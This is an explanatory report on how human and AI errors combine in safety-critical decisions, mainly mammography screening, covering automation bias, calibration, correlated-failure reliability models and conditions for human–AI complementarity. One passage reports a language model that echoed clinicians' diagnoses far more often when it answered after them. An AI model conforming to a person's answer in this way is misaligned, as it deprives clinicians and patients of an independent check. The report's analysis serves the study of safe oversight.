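# How human error and AI error combine in safety-critical decisions

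## A person, a fallible adviser and one final decision

In medicine, aviation, defence and other work where mistakes can kill, a person often makes the final decision after seeing the output of an AI system. An AI system used this way is called decision support. If the final decision is wrong, the person and the system have made a joint error, whichever of them erred first. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the common hope that each will catch the other's errors, but notes that recent studies cast doubt on it.

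In breast screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of a woman's breasts, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998 clinics have been able to use software that marks suspicious areas on the image. In the usual procedure, according to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Computer Aided Detection*, the radiologist first reads the image unaided, then switches on the marks, looks for anything overlooked and revises the first assessment if necessary. The designers of those early tools meant them only to draw attention to suspicious areas, and left the diagnosis to the radiologist. Newer systems also score the whole examination. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most other countries use two. England's National Health Service (NHS) has started inviting women to a trial that will test whether, with AI, most images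 need only one specialist instead of two. The trial is planned to include nearly 700,000 women, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

A radiologist makes a false negative error by failing to recall a woman with cancer, and a false positive error by recalling a healthy woman, which causes her anxiety and sometimes leads to a needless biopsy. The software makes the same two errors when it leaves a cancer unmarked or marks healthy tissue. Its makers can reduce one type of error by changing the threshold for marking, but this increases the other. Early tools had a very low threshold. In one study, a market-leading tool averaged about two marks per case, although screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

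### Four states, eight outcomes

Suppose the radiologist's own judgement and the software's output are each either right or wrong. That gives four combinations, and the final decision can be right or wrong in each, so there are eight possible outcomes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out all eight. The shares in the table below come from an invented audit of 1,000 cases in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a worked example for hospitals considering adopting a language model.

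| Person alone | Machine | Share of cases | The final decision is right if the person | The final decision is wrong if the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.5% | keeps the shared answer | abandons it |
| Right | Wrong | 6.0% | holds firm | switches to the machine's answer |
| Wrong | Right | 8.0% | switches to the machine's answer | holds firm |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.5% | looks again and finds another answer | keeps the shared answer |

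The clinician in this example is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. Suppose that whenever they agree, their shared answer is the final decision. If the clinician took the right side in every disagreement, the joint error rate would be 1.5%. If the clinician always took the wrong side, it would be 15.5%, far worse than either alone. Their individual error rates do not determine where in that range the joint rate will fall.

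Agreement between the person and the adviser does not always settle the final decision, though many models assume for convenience that it does. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers that surfaced between two screenings in a Swiss programme. In 26.1% of them, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the earlier screening and discussed it at a consensus meeting, but the cancer still went undiagnosed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair can recover from a shared mistake when there are more than two possible answers, because they may settle on one that neither first proposed. A decision can also be right by luck. Alberdi's group examined 5,839 reports on women with cancer and found that about 13.5% of the recalls were based on a spot that was not the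 cancer.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, counted how second readers changed first opinions. Four radiologists saw each case along with an earlier reading from either software or a colleague. They caught 20 of 52 missed cancers and cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. They also turned 55 of 998 correct all-clears into false alarms and dismissed 13 of 316 cancers that the first reading had found. In total, they removed 213 errors and added 68. But the radiologists gave no opinion of their own before seeing the first one, so nobody can tell which of the 68 began as a correct judgement that the first reading then influenced. To fill in the four-state table, someone has to record the person's judgement before the machine's output appears.

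### Leaning on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists who introduced the term in 1998, after studying pilots in simulated flights, described it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, for example by recalling a woman because the software marked healthy tissue, and errors of omission, in which the person misses what the machine did not flag. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows the person where to look again. In one experiment, the software left some cancers entirely unmarked. Radiologists reading without it found 54% of those cancers, while a comparable group reading with it found 33%.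 *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error among people choosing drugs with the help of computer alerts.

Complacency, a related idea, is a drop in vigilance towards a system that usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. The word implies blame, which may be misplaced. Alberdi and colleagues describe how people can make omission errors without being careless. A radiologist who knows that the software's marks are coming may let a doubtful case pass at first look that they would have recalled when working alone. If no mark then appears, the case is not recalled, so the software has changed the decision even though the radiologist followed the procedure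 exactly.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Older writing on automation calls them misuse and disuse. Usage varies, and Campagner and colleagues speak of "beneficial over-reliance" when a person who was wrong switches to a correct machine answer. Over-reliance describes what someone did, whereas automation bias is a claim about why they did it, which is much harder to establish. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* classed a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the program's wrong suggestion. That count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it needs a comparison with people who saw no advice. Even a change of mind can have different causes. Trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic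 Confidence* said they revised their ratings sometimes because the software had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves.

### A probability, a mistake and a changed answer

AI output may be a probability, may be wrong, and may change when someone runs the same input again. These three properties are easy to confuse.

A probabilistic output estimates what is likely, so it will be wrong in some cases even when the system works as designed. If each of 1,000 women has a 1% chance of cancer, about ten of them have it, and software that works correctly can still label those ten "low risk". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied software in Germany that scores each examination from 0 to 1. Examinations scoring below one cut-off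 are tagged "normal", and those scoring above another trigger an alert. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group. Someone also has to decide what to do with the estimate, which *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) treats as a separate problem. A 3% chance of cancer may be enough reason to recall a woman, even though she is probably healthy.

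Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Among women to whom a well-calibrated system assigns a 3% chance of cancer, about three in a hundred have it. A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell the sick from the healthy. The German programme diagnosed cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, so a system that gave every woman a 0.62% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for finding those with cancer. A score between 0 and 1 is also not necessarily a calibrated probability. The German developers set their cut-offs so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged "normal" and 1.5% would trigger an alert. These cut-offs determine how often the software flags an examination, but they don't make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of cancer. The distinction matters to the person using the software because badly expressed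 uncertainty can lead to over-reliance or neglect of good advice, as *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues for genetic testing.

A system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input, whether or not those outputs are correct. According to Watts, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A locked program that misses a cancer will miss it on every run, so running it again will not reveal the error. Language models, by contrast, produce text from a probability distribution, and how much they vary depends partly on how each word is chosen. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that between 1% and 7% of answers changed in their exact wording from run to run, because of near-ties between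 candidate words, rounding and hardware effects. A second model rated more than 99% of the answers equivalent in meaning, so the wording can change without changing the answer. The questions were about documents, so this result is weak evidence about diagnosis.

Two other kinds of change look similar. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an FDA discussion paper, which warns that generative systems can respond differently to similar inputs. A locked program can do this too, because similar inputs are not identical. Updates also change outputs. The German company updated its models three times during the study, so the same mammogram could have received a different score in 2023 than in 2021 even if each version was perfectly repeatable.

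### Reading independently and reading with advice

A clinic can use the machine as an independent second reader or as an adviser whose output the person sees before deciding. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used the first arrangement. Two radiologists and the software assessed each mammogram separately, and cases with the highest risk score went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see what the software had found. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, also describe triage, where the software's score determines how many people read the examination. A large Swedish trial called MASAI combined triage with advice. Examinations with the top score went to two radiologists who could see the software's marks, those just below to one radiologist who could see them, and the rest to one radiologist who could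 not.

Real products can combine advice given before a decision with a check made after it. In the German study, the "normal" tag counts as advice because it was already visible in the radiologist's worklist. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a high-scoring examination to be unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It will take years of follow-up to learn whether they were right to reject the rest.

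Independent reading needs a rule for resolving disagreements, and the choice of rule determines which type of error it reduces. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms to measure the effect of adding a second radiologist who could not see the first one's decision. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false positives. Even an independent human checker therefore reduced missed cancers while adding false positives, which is why many programmes send disagreements to arbitration.

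### Why a second check may not be a second check

A second checker is appealing because two readers who each miss one cancer in ten will both miss only one in a hundred, provided their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same cancers, they will both miss more than that. In the invented audit above, independent errors would overlap on 0.71% of cases, but the actual overlap is about double that.

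A checker who has seen the first answer is no longer independent. The best evidence on this comes from people checking other people. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women in England in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. Most centres either showed second readers the first decision or hid it, rather than doing both, so differences between centres may account for part of the gap.

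AI systems can also conform to people's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. In the other direction, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people who had AI assistance made errors more like the model's.

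Hiding the first answer removes only this influence. Two readers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some images are hard for everyone. Alberdi's group found that the software tended to fail on the same cancers that unaided radiologists missed.

A good argument for showing the advice anyway is that it carries information. If a tool rarely misses a cancer, the absence of a mark is useful evidence that a patient is healthy. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the AI's marks on the more suspicious examinations. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with two unaided radiologists, without recalling a larger share of healthy women. Radiologists who see the advice gain information but lose some independence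 from the tool. Whether the errors of person and machine then cancel or compound depends on how much information is gained, how much independence is lost, and in which cases.

No single kind of evidence can show how safely a person and an AI adviser will decide together. A mathematical model can calculate their joint error from their error rates and their error dependence, the degree to which they fail on the same cases (usually expressed as a covariance), but those inputs have to be measured separately. Repeated runs of one case measure non-determinism but cannot reveal a mistake that the system makes every time. Experimenters can isolate the effect of wrong advice by planting it, but volunteers in a test may not behave like clinicians with a full worklist. Trials in working clinics capture real behaviour, but their averages can mislead. In a British study of 50 readers and 180 cases, marking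 software made no significant difference overall. A reanalysis suggested that it had helped weaker readers with easy cancers and harmed stronger readers on difficult ones, so a clinic with a different case mix (the proportions of easy, hard and rare cases) might see a gain or a loss. Accident investigators can trace how one joint error happened but not how often such errors happen, because nobody reports the cases that the pair got right. Anyone who wants to use the pair in practice therefore has to combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

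## Reliability models: when two errors cancel and when they compound

The simplest argument for pairing a fallible person with a fallible AI rests on multiplying their miss rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies it to laboratory safety. Another research group had tested AI models on spotting laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour argues against judging a model by its score alone. Suppose a researcher working alone notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%. A hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it, and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the pair would miss 6% where the researcher alone would miss 20%. If a tired researcher on a night shift missed half of all hazards, adding the same AI would reduce the misses to 15%.

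This multiplication is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard the researcher missed than any other hazard. Radpour accepts this condition and argues that an advisory AI largely meets it, because a language model does not get tired or grow used to dangerous shortcuts. This is plausible for lapses of attention, since the exhaustion that makes someone overlook an open valve at 3 a.m. does not affect whether the AI notices it. But people also miss hazards because they are hard to recognise, such as the build-up of static electricity that preceded a laboratory explosion in 2023. An AI may find the same hazards hard to recognise.

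### Adding dependence to the calculation

To allow for this, the calculation needs one more term:

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(AI misses) + covariance

The covariance is the share of cases that both the human and the AI miss, minus the share expected by chance. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if they cluster on the same cases and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. Researchers often report a correlation instead, which is the covariance divided by a scaling factor. For miss rates of 20% and 30%, that factor is √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.183.

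*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models, though on quite different tasks. If we use that value as an illustration, the covariance is 0.41 × 0.183 = 0.075, and the person and the AI both miss 0.06 + 0.075 = 0.135, or about 13.5% of hazards. This joint miss rate can reach at most 20%, the person's own miss rate. The table shows what happens to 1,000 hazards in each case.

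| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.41 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 60 | 135 | 200 |
| Only the person misses | 140 | 65 | 0 |
| Only the AI misses | 240 | 165 | 100 |
| Neither misses | 560 | 635 | 700 |

The individual miss rates are the same in every column, but the AI can catch 140 of the hazards that the person misses in the first, 65 in the second and none in the third. A correlation of 0.41 therefore removes more than half of the benefit that Radpour calculates, though the pair still misses about a third fewer hazards than the person alone.

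A more accurate AI does not always make the pair more accurate. If a person misses 20% of hazards, adding an AI that misses 10%, all of them among those the person misses, leaves the pair missing 10%. The pair would miss only 6% with an AI that misses 30% of hazards independently of the person.

All of these figures assume that someone acts whenever either the person or the AI raises an alarm. This rule reduces misses, but it also means acting on false alarms from both. Suppose that in safe situations the researcher raises a false alarm 5% of the time and the AI 10%. If these errors are independent, at least one of them raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of safe situations. In 10,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous, the pair would catch 14 more hazards than the researcher alone (if the misses are independent too), but it would also raise about 940 more false alarms, and about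 94% of all its alarms would be false.

Radpour treats a false positive as operational friction and a false negative as a catastrophe, which may be fair when comparing one wasted inspection with one explosion. But the 6% figure depends on people continuing to act on the alarms, which is less certain when nearly all of them are false.

If the person and the AI tend to raise false alarms in the same situations, their combined false-alarm rate falls from 14.5% towards 10%, the AI's own rate. Overlapping misses can also help if people act only when both raise an alarm. Under that rule, the pair would miss 44% of hazards if their misses were independent, but 36.5% if the misses had a correlation of 0.41. Whether correlated errors do harm therefore depends partly on the rule for combining the two judgments.

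### Why separately built checkers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. For critical systems such as the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they proposed having separate teams each write a version of the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this work in *Modelling software design diversity* and explain why developing the versions separately does not make their failures independent.

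Their explanation starts from a model by Eckhardt and Lee, published in 1985 as *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Each input to the program has a difficulty, θ, which is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. If two teams truly work separately, then on any particular input their versions fail independently, and both fail with probability θ². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

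average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what the result would be if the failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, versions written by teams that never communicated will fail together more often than they would by chance.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and a randomly chosen version fails on each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, a single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail about 0.0034% of the time, but they both fail 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. This is because the first version fails only on the four difficult inputs, and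 when it does, the second version also fails with a probability of 64%.

The same reasoning applies to a radiologist and software that read the same mammogram separately. But a person and an algorithm differ more than two programming teams do, so their errors may overlap less. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 by giving each method of building a program its own set of input difficulties. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two sets, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The pair would then fail together less often than if their errors were independent.

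Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Recent evidence gives little reason to assume one for people and language models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated, strongly on a forecasting benchmark and more modestly on a set of other studies. The researchers then tried instructions meant to steer the model away from human errors, such as asking it to predict and correct them or to argue against the human's reasoning. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

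Experiments on software show the positive dependence directly. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program, and ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

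Yet combining versions helped in both experiments. When Knight and Leveson formed groups of three and took the majority answer, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. For the AI-written versions, majority voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 224 programming problems and twelve language models, voting among three versions delivered 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from the same model, it delivered less than 30%. A second checker can therefore be useful even when failures are dependent, but someone has to measure how much it adds.

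### A reader and a detector working in parallel

Researchers at what is now City St George's, University of London, extended this approach from software to people working with machines, using mammography as their case study. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a radiologist (the "reader") who uses marking software. They looked only at women who have cancer, so a failure in their models always means a missed cancer. The same equations describe false alarms, but with different numbers.

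Their parallel model follows the procedure that the designers of the software intended. The reader has to detect the features that matter and then classify them as probable cancer or not. The software helps only with detection, where it is enough for either of the two to pick up the cancer. The pair can still fail if both overlook it, or if at least one picks it up and the reader then wrongly dismisses it:

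P(missed cancer) = P(both overlook) + [1 − P(both overlook)] × P(reader dismisses)

P(both overlook) is again the product of the two individual probabilities plus a covariance. Suppose the reader overlooks 20% of cancers, the software overlooks 30%, and the reader dismisses 10% of the cancers that either one detects. The reader alone would miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%. The pair would miss 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 15.4% if they overlook cancers independently, and about 22% if their oversights have a correlation of 0.41. If the software never overlooked a cancer, the pair would still miss the 10% that the reader dismisses.

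This model is attractive because a clinic could test the reader and the software separately and then combine the results, much as an engineer does with two pumps. Strigini and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it was unsuitable for real use. The software's presence may change how well a reader detects or classifies, and readers may judge a spot differently depending on whether they or the software found it. Radiologists also do not necessarily detect first and classify afterwards as two conscious steps, so when they miss a cancer nobody can tell which step went wrong. And although readers are instructed to study the image before looking at the marks, nothing makes them do so, and they may start using both together without realising it.

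The paper suggests that it might be worth designing the procedure to make these assumptions true. Without evidence that a given procedure does this, the paper favors a model that does not need them.

### A reader who has seen the output

In the sequential model, the reader makes the decision after the software has produced its marks. Every cancer is either one that the software marked correctly or one that it failed to mark. Adding up the reader's failures in the two groups gives:

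P(reader fails) = P(reader fails given software right) × P(software right) + P(reader fails given software wrong) × P(software wrong)

This equation is true however the software influences the reader, because it contains no assumption about that influence. The two conditional failure rates are far apart if readers follow the software blindly, and may be equal if they ignore it. But these rates describe a reader who is using the software, so a clinic cannot work them out from tests of the reader alone.

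Some cancers are much harder to detect than others, for both the reader and the software, so Strigini and colleagues apply the equation separately to each class of cases and then average the results, weighted by how common each class is. Their example uses invented but realistic numbers for easy and difficult cancers. Difficult cancers make up 20% of the cancers in a trial but only 10% of those in real use (the "field").

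| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the software is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the software is wrong | 18% | 90% |

The reader fails with probability 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.143 on easy cancers and 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.605 on difficult ones. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235 in the trial and 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189 in the field. The reader and the software are the same in both settings, so the entire difference comes from the case mix.

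Suppose the designers can make the software fail a tenth as often, but only on one class of cancer. Easy cancers are nine times as common in the field. The next table gives the results for each choice of class, along with the software's own failure rate in the field.

| Version of the software | Software fails (field) | Reader fails (trial) | Reader fails (field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
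| Ten times better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 19.8% | 17.1% |

The improved version that is better on easy cancers hardly helps the reader, although someone comparing the two versions without a reader would choose it because it fails on 4.7% of cancers instead of 6.7%. Out of 1,000 cancers in the field, it correctly marks about 57 that the original failed to mark, but the reader finds only two more cancers as a result. The other version corrects about 37 of the original's failures, and the reader finds 18 more cancers.

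### How much the machine's errors matter

The difference between the two versions comes from how strongly the reader's success depends on the software's. Strigini and colleagues measure this with an index, t(x), where x stands for a class of cases:

t(x) = P(reader fails given software wrong) − P(reader fails given software right)

For easy cancers t is 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04, and for difficult ones it is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A value of 1 would mean that the reader is right exactly when the software is. Since P(software right) is 1 − P(software wrong), the sequential equation for each class becomes:

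P(reader fails) = P(reader fails given software right) + P(software wrong) × t(x)

Perfect software would eliminate the second term but leave the first. The first term is therefore a floor that better software cannot lower unless the reader also changes. In the example, the floor in the field is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 16.6%. With the original software, the reader fails on 18.9% of cancers, so perfect software would reduce that rate by only 2.3 percentage points. The version that is better on difficult cancers already reduces it by 1.8 points.

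Averages can hide this. Across the field mix, the software fails on 10.4% of cancers and t averages 0.086. Multiplying these and adding the floor gives 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 17.5%, which is lower than the true 18.9%. The missing 1.4 points are the covariance between the software's failure rate and t. It is positive because the software fails most often on difficult cancers, where its failures also do the most damage. If the software failed mainly where readers manage well without it, the covariance would be negative, and the same average failure rate would do less harm. The paper therefore advises designers to concentrate on cases where t is high and which are not too rare, instead of on the average.

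A designer cannot tell from a high t why the reader and the software fail together. For example, a class might contain two kinds of cancer in equal numbers. The reader and the software each miss 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, and the reader ignores the software. Across the whole class, the reader fails on 82% of the cancers that the software missed and on 18% of those it marked. That gives a t of 0.64, although the software has no influence on the reader, so improving it would save nobody. Strigini and colleagues warn about this possibility and suggest that it may be safer to treat t as a "coherence index", a measure of how far the two agree. Dividing the cases more finely might reveal the problem, but it could require a much larger trial.

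The value of t also does not measure how much better readers do with the software than without it. Readers who distrusted the marks and ignored them completely would have a t of zero, yet the marks could still distract them and make them do worse than they would alone. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues also warn, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, that the term "over-reliance" can lead to training that does not address the real cause.

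Case mix also affects these measurements. The reader fails on 61% of the cancers that the software missed in the trial, and on 46% in the field. Readers behaved identically within each class in both settings, but the trial contained a larger share of difficult cancers. The higher figure therefore does not show that readers in the trial relied more on the software. A reported rate of following wrong advice means little without a description of the cases.

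Researchers have good reason to use an unrepresentative mix. If six women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10.4% of those cancers, a clinic would have to screen about 160,000 women to collect 100 cancers that the software missed. Trials therefore include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. Analysts can adjust for different shares of easy and difficult cancers, as in the example, but this doesn't correct for changes in how radiologists read the images. A radiologist who knows that many of the images show cancer may read them differently from one who expects cancer to be rare.

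### When a better machine changes the person

All the predictions above assume that the software improves while the reader's reactions stay the same. An improved system's failures might still get past people more often for two reasons, only one of which involves a change in behaviour.

Improving a system changes the mix of failures that remain. In the example, readers in the field miss 46% of the cancers that the original software missed. With the version that is better on easy cancers, the figure rises to 80%, although the readers are as skilled and attentive as before. This version rarely misses easy cancers, so most of those it does miss are difficult ones, which readers also tend to miss. A hospital that tracked only how often its radiologists corrected the software would see an alarming decline, even though they were missing slightly fewer cancers overall.

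People may also grow complacent as a system improves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses this for self-driving cars on public roads, where a safety driver has to take over when something goes wrong. As the software improves, the drivers probably become less aware of their surroundings and less ready to believe that they need to step in. They may then intervene less often both because the car is safer and because they are worse at noticing danger, so a drop in interventions does not show that the car has become safer.

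Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that people find the effort of staying vigilant less worthwhile as errors become rarer. An employer who wants people to keep checking carefully therefore has to pay them much more as the AI becomes more reliable.

In the example, the software that is better on difficult cancers reduces the reader's failures in the field from 18.9% to 17.1%. That gain would disappear if readers came to trust the software, searched the unmarked parts of the image less carefully, and missed 47% of the easy cancers it fails to mark instead of 18%. This would be a large change in behaviour, but a clinic might not notice it for a long time because it would affect only about six cancers in every hundred.

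Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would adapt this much in breast screening. Cancers are rare and the software is set to miss few of them, so most readers would not see enough of its failures to notice that it had improved. Their argument is reasonable if the improvement is gradual and unannounced, but it seems weaker if readers hear from the hospital or colleagues that the new version is much better.

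The paper also considers the objection that such changes make its models useless, and that only large trials in realistic conditions can settle the matter. Its answer is that those trials may be infeasible, and that an explicit model at least lets an analyst include what psychologists know about how people respond to more reliable machines. According to the paper, the predictions should be a good guide for small changes to the software. After a large change, someone has to measure the reader's conditional failure rates again.

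## Decision models: how a person must use advice for the pair to do better

The sequential model treats the reader's response to the software as something to measure. It does not show which responses would make the pair more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementarity. Campagner and colleagues worked out how a person must use the advice to achieve complementarity, without assuming anything about how people reason.

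### What each side has to correct

Their framework sorts every case by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right, which gives the eight outcomes described earlier. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in two of their clinical data sets. In one, radiologists looked for abnormalities in knee MRI scans. In the other, endoscopists diagnosed lesions of the colon and rectum from video clips.

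| Person at first | AI | Final decision | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | stayed wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | found the right answer anyway | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | accepted right advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
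| Right | Wrong | Right | overruled wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | abandoned a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. Complementarity then requires two inequalities to hold, where each P is a share of all cases:

Human correction: P(overruled wrong advice) > P(rejected right advice)

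Algorithmic correction: P(accepted right advice) > P(followed wrong advice)

When the person and the AI agree, the pair is right exactly when each of them is, so the pair can do better or worse than either one only when they disagree. In a disagreement, the pair does better than the AI if the person overrules wrong advice and worse if the person rejects right advice, so it beats the AI overall if and only if human correction holds. Likewise, the pair does better than the unaided person if the person accepts right advice and worse if the person follows wrong advice, so it beats the person overall only if algorithmic correction holds.

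Often only one of the two conditions, human correction or algorithmic correction, needs checking, because a pair that beats its more accurate member also beats the other. Human correction is enough when the AI is more accurate, and algorithmic correction is enough when the person is.

Real doctors sometimes change their answer even when the AI gave the same one. In both comparisons, this helps the pair when it corrects a shared mistake and hurts it when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

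In the 1,548 decisions in the knee data, the radiologists alone were right in 1,181 (76%), the AI in 1,242 (80%) and the pair in 1,196 (77%). The radiologists overruled wrong advice 202 times but rejected right advice 238 times, which put the pair 36 correct decisions behind the AI. They also abandoned 11 right answers that they and the AI had both given and corrected one mistake that both had made, a net loss of ten that left the pair 46 behind. Compared with working alone, the radiologists gained 46 correct decisions by accepting right advice, lost 21 by following wrong advice and lost the same net ten on shared answers, so they ended 15 ahead.

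In the colorectal data, the endoscopists alone were right in 77% of 10,580 decisions, the AI in 73% and the pair in 80%. Both inequalities held, because the endoscopists rejected wrong advice more often than right advice (954 times to 251) and followed right advice more often than wrong advice (827 times to 540). They still followed wrong advice more than twice as often as they rejected right advice. This pair had far more over-reliance than the other pair, but only this pair achieved complementarity.

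### The "dominance trap"

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven data sets. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts and cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| Task | AI | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Overruled the AI when it was wrong | Accepted the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
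| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

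Assistance made the doctors more accurate in all seven tasks. They failed to beat the AI alone only in the four tasks where it was more accurate than they were to begin with. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can make people less willing to correct it, and that this over-reliance then keeps the pair from using the doctor's strengths.

The counts do not fit that explanation well, because under-reliance caused most of the shortfall. In the four failures, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer at least 84% of the time, but doctors rarely accepted right advice. If the knee radiologists had never followed wrong advice, they would have been right in 1,217 cases, still fewer than the AI's 1,242. If they had accepted right advice in 93 of the 284 cases where they needed it, rather than in 46, the pair would have beaten the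 AI.

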